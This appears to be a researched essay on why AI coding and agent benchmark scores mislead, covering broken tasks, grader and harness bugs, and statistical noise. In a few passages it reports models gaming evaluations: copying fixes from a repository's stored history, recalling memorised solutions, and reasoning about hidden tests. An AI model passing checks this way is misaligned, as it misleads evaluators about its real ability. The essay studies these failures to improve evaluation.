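OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-Bench Pro after five months because of an audit that *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates to July 2026. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed their own view before looking at the filter's analysis.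 They judged 249 broken (34.1%).

The reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests. This was the label engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so any faults among the other 445 would add to the total.

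These are OpenAI's judgments about benchmarks on which it competes, and outsiders can't easily check them. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody else can recalculate the scores using only the sound tasks. However, Epoch AI also has a low opinion of the older benchmark, which its *SWE-bench Verified* page labels "Flawed".

### The ceiling on an honest score

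Suppose that a share b of the tasks rejects every correct answer, and that a model solves a share p of the rest. Its score is then:

score = (1 − b) × p

On SWE-bench Verified, the 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, so a model that solved every sound task would score only 83.6%. The best score in February 2026 was 80.9%, which, taken at face value, would mean that the model solved 97% of the sound tasks.

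But models do pass some faulty tasks. If q is the share of faulty tasks that a model passes, the formula becomes:

score = (1 − b) × p + b × q

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. If a model that scored 80.9% also passed 31 faulty tasks, it would have solved 89% of the sound ones, compared with 97% if all its passes were on sound tasks. The same score could therefore come from a model that solves nearly all the sound tasks or from one that still fails about a tenth of them.

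On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score went past the ceiling. It rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% of 731 tasks is 587 passes:

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Score from solving every sound task and no others | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Fewest broken tasks passed by a model scoring 80.3% | 56 | 105 |

Some of these passes came on tasks with low-coverage tests. These tasks count as broken because their tests accept incomplete work, but correct solutions pass them too. Excluding them removes about 30 tasks from the agent-assisted count and 69 from the engineers' count. The top model must then have passed at least 26 or 36 tasks, depending on the count, that OpenAI considered unfair to correct solutions. Those minimums assume that it solved every other task. If it solved 90% of the others, it passed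 about half of the unfair ones.

A model can pass an unfair task by guessing what the tests require. Projects have naming habits, so an agent that has read the surrounding code may well choose the same function name as the original developer. A model can also pass because it has seen the answer. These audits count tasks as "broken" whether they reject many good solutions or nearly all of them, so (1 − b) is only an approximate ceiling.

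### Memorised solutions

Contamination means that a model saw a benchmark's tasks or solutions during training. Both benchmarks draw on public code, which many developers use as training data. A model that has memorized the original fix has also memorized the arbitrary details that an overly strict test requires. Contamination therefore raises scores most on tasks with such tests, where ability makes the least difference.

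OpenAI found that its own model, GPT-5.2, had learned about a later version of the Django web framework than the one it was working on. The tests for one Django task, django-14725, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

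OpenAI then tested for contamination more widely. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, it gave GPT-5 the description, tests and original fix. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out what GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorized. Another model rated how much each reply revealed. The strongest cases were also checked for hints that GPT-5 might have given away.

All three models recalled details of some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced the fix to a username check, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact condition that a developer had added to Django's login code. The published example for Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence, because the several lines it quoted word for word were ones that the fix deleted. Opus 4.5 could have learned them from the old code without seeing the fix.

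The test shows that the models had seen some solutions, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI found that contamination in SWE-Bench Pro was rarer and milder, and no model could recite a complete fix. Developers have since added warnings to their own results. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro when it announced GPT-5.5, and Anthropic said when it announced Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench.

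An agent can also find a task's existing solution while it works. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the fix from the project's stored history of changes. The Decoder reports that with the replacement benchmark, DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. It is unclear from these scores alone whether GPT-5.5 was worse at the SWE-Bench Pro tasks or just copied less.

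A team that keeps optimizing against such a benchmark gets poor guidance from it. At 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a model fails about 95 tasks. If it passes 31 of the 82 faulty ones, the other 51 make up more than half of its failures. Engineers who read those transcripts looking for weaknesses in the model may find nothing to fix, or may change behaviour that was correct. The team also keeps changes that make the model better at guessing hidden names or recalling old code from GitHub, because they raise the score.

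### When following the instructions loses

An unfair test may lower some models' scores more than others'. Suppose one of the METR tasks with the misconfigured threshold has a target of 90% accuracy. An agent that reaches exactly 90% and stops fails, while an equally capable one that continues to 91% passes. Anthropic complains that this misconfiguration penalised its Claude models.

Averaging over more trials wouldn't have removed this error, because it depends on a habit of the model and recurs every time. It could also lead a developer to reject a real improvement, since a new version of the model that followed instructions more closely would score lower on these tasks than the old one.

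METR found many other tasks that needed repair. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update to the benchmark, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, usually because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring contained a mistake. It also revised its estimates of how long people take on some tasks. The estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one early version of GPT-4. METR also added 73 tasks, so these shifts don't show how much the repairs mattered.

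### Tests that accept wrong answers

Low-coverage tests instead raise scores by letting faulty patches pass. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for such tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller, 300-task version. One example is from seaborn, a charting library. A user wanted its curve-fitting function to handle missing values in either input, x or y. The original test covers only the case where both inputs have missing values. An IBM agent's patch removed missing values from each input separately and raised an error if the remaining lengths differed. It passed the test but would fail for a user with a missing value only in x.

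To find such cases, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional tests for each task. They ran these on the original developer's fix and on patches from agents that had already passed. When a patch behaved differently from the fix, two of the researchers examined the code to decide whether the old tests had been too weak. They confirmed weak tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed those tasks, 92 were wrong.

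SWE-bench's grader also had a fault. After the tests run, a program called a parser reads the log to work out which tests passed. When a log entry ran over two lines, the parser could mistake a comment for the name of a test. Correcting the parser changed the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches. Together, the weak tests and the parser had let through 169 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite.

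Yu and colleagues emphasise the effect on rankings, where 11 of the 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard changed place, but the effect on scores was small. The leading agent dropped from 55.0% to 53.6% and the runner-up from 54.2% to 53.6%, tying them. Leaderboard positions that rest on such narrow gaps were never very informative. The method also misses some faults, because it can only examine tasks that at least one agent has passed, and it only finds a fault if GPT-4o generates a test for the case that the original tests overlooked.

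The gap is much larger when human reviewers judge more than whether the code works. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared test results with reviews by METR staff on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests on 38% of attempts. The staff reviewed 15 of its patches, including 4 that had passed, and judged none ready to merge into the project. They estimated that the 4 that had passed would need another 26 minutes of human work on average. One of these had a mistake in its main function, and all 4 lacked adequate tests of their own.

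Four patches are too few to support a general rate, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. In a follow-up, METR (2026) addressed both problems by asking four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had previously accepted, and they did not know whether a patch came from a person or a model. They approved only 68% of the human patches. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would count as 50%.

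After this adjustment, the approval rate was still 24 points below the test score on average. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had bugs or broke other parts of the project, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

Only the patches that don't work are false positives in Yu and colleagues' sense. A patch that fixes the bug in ugly code rightly passes a test of whether the bug is fixed. The mistake is to read the score as the share of real problems that an agent could resolve without help. METR also cautions that its result doesn't establish a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally revises a patch after review. But a team that hill-climbs on the tests alone gets no reward for improving the code in the ways that maintainers care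 about, and METR warned in 2025 that gains on such tests might not make programmers more productive.

METR's follow-up and OpenAI's review measured different things, so their figures on false negatives are not directly comparable. OpenAI took 138 tasks that a strong model kept failing, asked whether the tests could reject good work, and found faults in 82. METR had maintainers judge whether 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, deserved to be merged. They found a valid patch wrongly rejected on only one task, but a patch can be wrong even when its test is unfair. The maintainers also turned down almost a third of the accepted human patches, so they may have rejected some working AI patches over style. With only 27 tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR's result doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about the hardest tasks, but it suggests that most failures by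 the agents of 2024 and 2025 were real.

### Why stronger agents expose more faults

An unfair test does little harm to a model that would have failed anyway. The ceiling formula shows how this changes as models improve. The table below assumes that 16.4% of tasks reject every correct answer, as in the estimate for SWE-bench Verified, and that the model would solve those tasks as often as the others if the tests were fair:

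| Share of tasks the model can solve | Measured score | Points lost | Share of failures that are false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.7% | 3.3 | 4% |
| 50% | 41.8% | 8.2 | 14% |
| 90% | 75.2% | 14.8 | 60% |
| 97% | 81.1% | 15.9 | 84% |

A reader of 25 failed transcripts from the weakest of these models would expect to find one unfair result, and could easily take it for an oddity. With the strongest model, about 21 of the 25 would be unfair, even though the benchmark is equally faulty in both cases. The grading errors in CORE-Bench were found in the same way.

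As models improve, repeated failure also becomes stronger evidence that a task is broken. When every model is weak, a task that none of them solves may be hard rather than broken. Anthropic advises that if a frontier model fails all 100 trials of a task, the task is usually broken. It cites Terminal-Bench, where some tasks required a script but didn't specify where to save it, though the tests checked only one location.

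Capable agents also find solutions that the test's designers never considered. In a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, Opus 4.5 noticed a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the expected answer would have. The grader marked the solution as a failure. A weaker model that applied the policy in the obvious way would have passed.

A low-coverage test stays hidden until some agent passes its task, because before then it has accepted no wrong patches. Yu and colleagues' method could therefore check only the 81.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that agents had passed at the time of their study.

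A few faults can decide the result for a very reliable agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives broken tasks as one reason METR doesn't report the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time, since they would affect that figure much more than the 50% figure. If 2% of short tasks rejected every correct answer, an agent that never made a mistake would score 98% on them and miss the 99% mark.

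## How do faults in running an evaluation change scores without raising an error?

A benchmark can report a wrong score even if every task is sound and every grading rule is fair. Other software runs the agent, determines when the grader runs, stores the result and adds up the totals. A fault in that software seldom stops the evaluation and usually just changes the score.

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, looked for such faults by recalculating parts of two public leaderboards from the files their maintainers had released. The leaderboards were those of HAL, the Princeton project that runs CORE-Bench, and τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Liu found four errors, three of them in HAL, without running any agents or calling any models.

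*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation harness built partly to prevent this kind of mistake. The harness accepts almost any scaffold, logs every model call and tracks the cost. The team validated it with 21,730 trials of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000, and fixed bugs in the logging and model-access libraries while doing so. They found a serious fault in one of their own scaffolds for τ-bench's airline tasks only after paying for the runs, when they used a language model to search the logs. The scaffold, called Few-Shot, showed the model worked examples, some of which came from the test itself. The team removed the results from HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025.

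### Trials that never reached the grader

In the airline tasks, an agent changes flight reservations for a customer played by a language model. HAL ran nine models in both Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for this benchmark, and Generalist, its own all-purpose scaffold. Liu compared them on the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. Generalist's published score was 13 points lower overall, and lower with eight of the nine models. A reader could easily conclude that a general-purpose agent does much worse on specialised work.

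The gap came from the way Generalist ended its conversations. τ-bench calls its grader only when a conversation formally ends. That happens when the agent uses a tool that closes the conversation, such as a transfer to a human agent, or when the simulated customer replies with a special stop marker. A Generalist trial went like this:

1. Generalist worked on the task in its own loop until it had finished.
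2. It sent the customer one closing message and exited.
3. If it had transferred the customer to a human along the way, the conversation had formally ended and the grader had run.
4. If not, everything depended on the customer's reply to the closing message. The customer had not asked for that message and usually answered without the stop marker.
5. Generalist had already exited, so there was no further turn in which the conversation could end. The grader never checked the database, and HAL stored the trial with a reward of zero.

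Ungraded trials scored zero, as graded failures do, so the score did not distinguish between them. The grader ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's trials and 51% of Generalist's. The ungraded trials ended well before the step limit, after a median of nine actions, with a message to the customer as the last entry.

Liu then graded the missing trials. He took the agent's own tool calls from the logs, replayed them in a fresh copy of the environment and applied τ-bench's own reward function. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, while Tool-Calling's barely moved because the grader had already seen nearly all its trials. The 13-point gap became a tie. The results for each model were:

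| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, every trial graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

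The correction raised Generalist's score with every model, but it changed which scaffold scored higher only with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each Generalist figure rests on 40 to 82 trials, so the remaining gaps of a few points mean little. The correction matters more when comparing individual runs, because it reversed the order of 48 of the 351 possible pairs among the two scaffolds' 27 runs.

The correction is weaker evidence of hidden ability than the 13-point gain suggests, because most of the gain came from tasks whose reference solution only looks things up. τ-bench passes a trial on such a task if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing could pass. The same lenient rule applies to Tool-Calling, so the comparison between the scaffolds is fair, but these passes are weak evidence that Generalist could do the tasks. The evidence is stronger on tasks that require a change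 to the database, where Generalist's score rose from 0.28 to 0.33. Liu found 23 ungraded trials that pass on those tasks. In each one, the agent had made the required change itself, but HAL had recorded a failure.

The tie also doesn't show that the two designs are equally good. They had different step limits, and Tool-Calling's instructions included the airline's policy, while Generalist had to open a file to read it. In addition, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or wording, according to HAL's page for *τ-bench (airline, original)*.

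### Doubled costs and the grader's actions

HAL plots accuracy against cost so that readers can find the cheapest agent that is good enough. Liu found that many of the reported costs were twice the actual costs. When a scaffold calls a model, the request may pass through a general-purpose library and then through the model provider's software. HAL's logging tool recorded a call at both layers, with the same reply and token count, and the harness added both entries to the total.

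Not every run took that route, so the error varied between runs. Of 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly double the true token count and 46 had the correct count. On the airline leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning in Tool-Calling had a listed cost of $149.98, but the run actually cost $74.99. Either price is believable for 50 tasks. HAL's developers had noticed the duplicates, since they removed redundant logged calls before analysing their transcripts, but the code that calculated costs did not remove them.

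The harness doubled only some of the costs, which can change which agent appears cheaper, and this may have happened on CORE-Bench. CORE-Agent's two runs with Claude Opus 4.5 are listed at $153 and $169, and Claude Code's at $87. If only CORE-Agent's costs were doubled, its runs really cost about $77 and $85, and Claude Code was slightly more expensive. HAL has confirmed that the fault affects its cost columns unevenly but has not recalculated them.

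HAL's archived records also listed actions that the agent never took. τ-bench's environment keeps a list of every action performed in it. The grader replays the reference solution in the same environment, which adds the reference actions to that list. HAL then saved the whole list as the agent's actions. The same replay step caused the error in Chen's harness.

Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, yet the record showed a complete and correct solution. A researcher counting the agent's actions in these records would include some of the grader's, and a developer using them to train a model would train it partly on the grader's answers.

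Cutting off the end of each record would remove most but not all of these actions. When a Generalist trial ended with a transfer to a human, the harness added the closing message after the grader had run, so the reference actions are in the middle of the record. Liu tested the effect by replaying the stored actions from tasks with at least two reference steps. The replay reproduced the recorded reward in 70% of records, and in 92% after he removed the grader's actions.

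### Scores that change when a new grader reads an old file

Benchmark maintainers revise their graders, so old and new results are not directly comparable. τ²-bench has a command that replays a saved trial and scores it with the current grader. Liu ran it on public files with four versions of the software, varying the grading code and the task data separately.

The largest error came from telecom tasks, where both the customer and the agent have tools. The benchmark also has a solo mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer. The regrading command identified solo files by a single agent name. Four files came from a closely related solo agent with a different name, so the command treated them as ordinary conversations and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Every replayed call to one of those tools returned "not found".

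An earlier design might have stopped when the calls failed, but a recent release had made the replay more lenient so that old files would still work after the tools changed. The command printed a warning for each failed call, carried on, and graded an environment in which those steps had never taken effect. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 0.99 to 0.17, and the command finished without an error. A file from the agent that the command did recognise kept its recorded score, which is good evidence that the name check caused the drop.

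Smaller shifts are easier to miss than a drop of 82 points, which someone who knew the old score would probably question. Another τ²-bench release revised the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. Its change log listed the fixes but included no warning that old and new scores were no longer comparable. When Liu regraded 800 trials from four older files, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The changes in the models' scores ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

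Even a correct and well-announced repair to a grader can make it misleading to compare new scores with old ones. τ²-bench's maintainers corrected the grading of its banking tasks, warned users about the change, and published scores from before and after. The change moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth among 17 entries. Results for version 2.0 of the benchmark are on a separate leaderboard.

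### How well the audit holds up

Liu reported the errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three HAL errors in its own archive, and the team added notices to the leaderboard. The team now describes the Generalist scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with the Tool-Calling scores. By 3 November it had not changed the archived records, and the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports.

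HAL's confirmation came before Liu posted a correction to his own analysis in early November. Liu identifies a graded trial mainly by finding the reference actions that the grader leaves in the record. At first he counted them only when they were at the end, so he missed 73 Generalist trials with a copy in the middle and overstated the ungraded share. HAL's reply is therefore strong support for the existence of the three errors, but the revised figures of 51% and 0.43 come only from Liu.

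To check those figures, he reran the grader at the point where each conversation ended and got the recorded reward for all 1,951 graded trials. His offline method was less exact for Generalist, where it agreed with the recorded reward in 84% of graded trials. Almost all the disagreements were passes that his method marked as failures, so the corrected score is more likely to be too low than too high.

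It is less certain that other benchmarks have similar errors. Liu examined two leaderboards and expects such errors elsewhere because other benchmarks combine the same kinds of parts, but he did not survey them. He also notes that none of the errors changes which generation of models is stronger. They affect finer comparisons, such as which scaffold to use or which agent offers better value.

### Memory limits that end a trial

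Problems with the computers that run an evaluation can also change its scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, the benchmark of command-line tasks, on its own cluster and got scores that did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

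Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The software that runs containers lets users set both a guaranteed amount, which it reserves in advance, and a hard limit, above which it kills the container. Anthropic's setup used the recommended figure for both.

If the kill limit equals a task's recommended memory, there is no room for a brief peak. Suppose the recommendation is 4 GB, and the agent's programs normally use 3 GB but need 4.2 GB for a second while installing a library. With a kill limit of 4 GB, the container is killed in that second and the trial ends, even if the agent was about to succeed. With a higher limit, the container could use spare memory briefly and then release it. The company that hosts trials for the official leaderboard allows temporary excesses like this.

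Anthropic measured the effect by running the benchmark in six configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no limit at all. It kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. Three of the configurations show the pattern:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate from strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
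| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | about +2 points, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount prevented most of the crashes but added few passes. Anthropic found that the agent would have failed most of the crashing tasks anyway. So the strict limit stopped some trials that would have passed, but fewer than you would expect from the error rate.

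Above that point, the extra resources began to change the test. Infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can explain less than half of the gain. The rest probably came from approaches that need a lot of memory. In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models start by installing the standard Python packages for data analysis. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent starts writing its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which can succeed under a tight or a generous limit.

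Tight and generous limits are both reasonable, but they favor different agent behavior. A team that hill-climbs under a tight limit will tend to keep changes that make its agent use less memory, even if its customers have plenty. The 6-point spread, about five tasks on an 89-task benchmark, is also large compared with many leads on leaderboards.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and providing five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. On Terminal-Bench, more memory also raised the scores of several Anthropic models, but the company did not test other developers' models rigorously. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because its model service responds more slowly when busy, but it has not measured this.

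### Faults at other stages

Evaluations often use a small piece of code to extract the answer from an agent's reply before grading it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) studied how scaffolds affect scores on safety benchmarks and, as a side test, ran three commercial agent frameworks. One set of questions had two options, A and B. If the scoring code could not find an answer in the expected form, it fell back on a pattern that matched any standalone capital letter. When a reply began "I can determine that...", the code took the pronoun "I" as the answer and marked it wrong.

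The error affected some frameworks more than others. Replies averaged a single character from CrewAI and 765 characters from OpenAI's framework. The code usually read the short replies correctly, but the long ones often triggered the false match, so CrewAI appeared to be 48 points better. When Gringras restricted the pattern to valid letters, the gap fell to 15 points, and he attributes the rest to formatting too. The faulty pattern had introduced errors of 32 to 41 points.

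In the same side test, the code that loaded questions from a social bias benchmark also left out the answer options. The models never chose "unknown", the option that shows a model declining to guess from a stereotype, because they never saw it. The resulting score of 0% looked like evidence that commercial frameworks make models far more biased. Gringras found both faults by reading the prompts and replies. His main study avoided the letter bug because its scoring code, written earlier and in less of a hurry, checked each extracted letter against the list of options.

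A mistake can also enter after all the grading is done. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's program also subtracted a penalty proportional to β² when it chose the best fit. This is a form of regularisation, commonly used to keep a fitted curve from following noise too closely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calls this penalty a mistake because it made every curve flatter than the data justified.

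A flatter curve raises the estimated time horizon of a strong model. Suppose a model clearly succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks. If β is 1, the formula puts its time horizon at 9 hours. If the penalty lowers β to 0.9, the estimate rises to 11.5 hours, and the benchmark has too few very long tasks to rule this out. For a weak model, most of the evidence is failures on tasks longer than its horizon, so a flatter curve lowers the estimate.

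Removing the penalty lowered METR's time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The mistake had also made progress look somewhat faster, because it lowered the estimates for weak models and raised those for strong ones. The error was still small compared with the uncertainty METR already reported, which often extends to a factor of two in either direction.

A defect in the evaluation harness can also distort a comparison between two models. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a talk by Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra. He was testing a new model as a data analyst, and it beat its predecessor by nine points. Before reporting this to the company's researchers, he read the transcripts. The new model tended to limit the number of rows its database queries returned by adding a LIMIT clause, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness.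 After he fixed the harness, much of the gain disappeared.

Arize sells software for evaluating agents, and its account does not identify the models, the defect or how much of the gain remained. If the account is right, the defect probably lowered the old model's score but not the new model's. A developer who trusted the nine-point gain would have overestimated how much the model had improved, though not necessarily how good the new model was.

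### Why these faults stay silent

These faults all produced plausible numbers. A trial that never reached the grader gets a zero, as a failed one does, and a doubled bill looks like the bill for a more expensive model. Gringras points out that both of his false findings had believable explanations, since a framework could well change how a model answers. METR's inflated horizons fitted a trend that was already rising quickly.

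Liu argues that such errors tend to arise between components that are each sensible. It is reasonable to add up every logged call to avoid missing one, to grade a conversation when it ends, and to replay the reference solution in the real environment. Errors appear when a library logs the same call at two layers, or when a scaffold ends a conversation in a way that the benchmark's developers did not expect. Different people usually write these components, often years apart, so a reviewer who reads only one may find nothing wrong.

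Such clashes are more likely with agents because, in a test like τ-bench, the agent's behaviour determines whether the grader runs at all. A simple question-and-answer test uses one function to compare the answer with a key, and that function runs whatever the model does.

Liu's explanation fits the HAL errors and Anthropic's memory limits well. It fits Gringras's letter pattern and METR's penalty less well, because each of those two was wrong on its own and a careful reviewer could have spotted it.

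Anthropic found its problem because it could compare its scores with the official leaderboard and had counted container errors separately from the agent's failures. Many evaluators don't publish such a count. Liu cites a review of 50 code repositories for agent research, none of which reported how many runs had failed or been skipped. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether the agent failed a task or its run was never graded.

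## When does a rising score mean no real improvement?

A score can rise by luck even when the tasks are sound, the grader is fair and the evaluation harness grades every trial, because an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. A team that tries many changes and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to keep a change that had a lucky run.

### The best of 20 useless changes

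Suppose a benchmark has 500 independent tasks and an agent's true pass rate is 80%. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true rate:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 points

Now suppose a team tests 20 changes, none of which has any effect. Each version scores 80% on average, but the highest of the 20 scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above that, so the winning change looks about 3.3 points better than the original. The expected lead would be 2.1 points with five changes and 4.5 with 100. This is a form of selection bias, and if the team ran the winner again, it would score 80% on average.

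The calculation gives every version an 80% chance of passing each task. Real agents pass some tasks every time and fail others every time, so luck affects their scores less when all the versions attempt the same tasks. When Liu and Han reran unchanged systems on hard tasks, a median of 13% of the tasks flipped between pass and fail. At that rate, scores on 500 tasks would vary by about 1.1 points from run to run, and the best of 20 useless changes would look 2.1 points better.

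Small benchmarks are noisier. Cline's six runs of one configuration on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench ranged from 43% to 49%, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 2.4 points. With that much noise, the best of 20 useless changes would look about 4.4 points better, not counting any differences in memory or computing power between runs.

A lucky score also makes later improvements harder to detect. If the team records 83.3% as its new baseline, a change that raises the true pass rate from 80% to 82% has only about a 22% chance of beating it. If the team reran the baseline alongside the new version, the better version would score higher about 79% of the time. Without the rerun, the team may wrongly conclude that it has reached a peak.

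Selection can also favour one company's model over another's. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) notes that a company may try many configurations for its new model, then compare it with rivals' scores copied from older runs. He found that Anthropic and Google both listed Claude Opus 5 at 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while Meta listed it at 68.3%. Marie attributes gaps this large to differences in the test setup. The published tables don't show how much of the gap, if any, comes from one company having tried more configurations.

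### Real losses that a test misses

Noise can also hide a real loss. Suppose a change lowers the true pass rate from 80% to 77%, about the size of a drop that Anthropic found in Claude Code. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that exists. A common standard is 80% power, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of trials that each version needs is then:

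n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. With pass rates of 0.80 and 0.77, n is about 2,900, nearly six times the number of tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Running each version once on 500 tasks would detect the drop only about one time in five. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a drop half as large takes nearly four times as many trials.

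These figures assume that the two versions attempt unrelated sets of tasks. Running both on the same tasks needs fewer trials, because a hard task lowers both scores and cancels out of the comparison. Only the tasks where the versions disagree show which one is better. If d is the share of tasks where they disagree, the number of tasks needed is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

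For the same drop from 80% to 77%, this gives:

| Tasks where the versions disagree | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 34% (the results are unrelated) | 2,900 |
| 13% | 1,100 |
| 5% | 430 |

At 13%, a team with a 500-task benchmark would need to run each version two or three times on every task. The extra runs make the comparison more precise for those 500 tasks, but they don't show whether the result holds on other tasks.

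Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, used a paired test to compare entries in a machine-learning competition. The leading entries tended to fail on the same examples, which is when pairing helps most. But after correcting for the number of comparisons, the test could distinguish the first-place entry from only two of the next nine.

A team that treats "no significant difference" as "no difference" can accept one small loss after another. Five changes that each lower the score by one point would probably all pass a 500-task test, and together they would lower it by five points.

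### What each look at a test set gives away

More trials don't help when a system has adapted to the particular tasks in the test. The traditional safeguard is a held-out set of tasks not used in development. But each time developers use a held-out score to decide what to try next, they learn something about that set.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes this for an AI agent that trains models, asks how well each one does on a validation set, and reports the best. The concern is the difference between two error rates:

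gap = error on new data − error on the validation set

After many rounds the gap can in principle become large, because the agent may have tuned its model to the validation examples.

Blum and Hardt show that an attacker can raise a test score using only the scores of earlier submissions, without seeing any answers or learning anything about the subject. Suppose a test has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, and an attacker submits random lists of guesses. About half the lists score above 50% by luck, and those lists average about 50.6%. The attacker keeps them and takes a majority vote on each question, which combines their small advantages. After 1,000 submissions, the combined list would score about 61% on those 4,000 questions but still only 50% on any others.

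A simulation of this attack used 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. It returned every score to five decimal places, as Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, did. The public score became strongly misleading as the number of submissions increased, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

The Ladder is a leaderboard method that publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the entrant can't tell a slightly better submission from a slightly worse one. With a margin of one percentage point, an entrant's published score can change only about 100 times, however many submissions they make.

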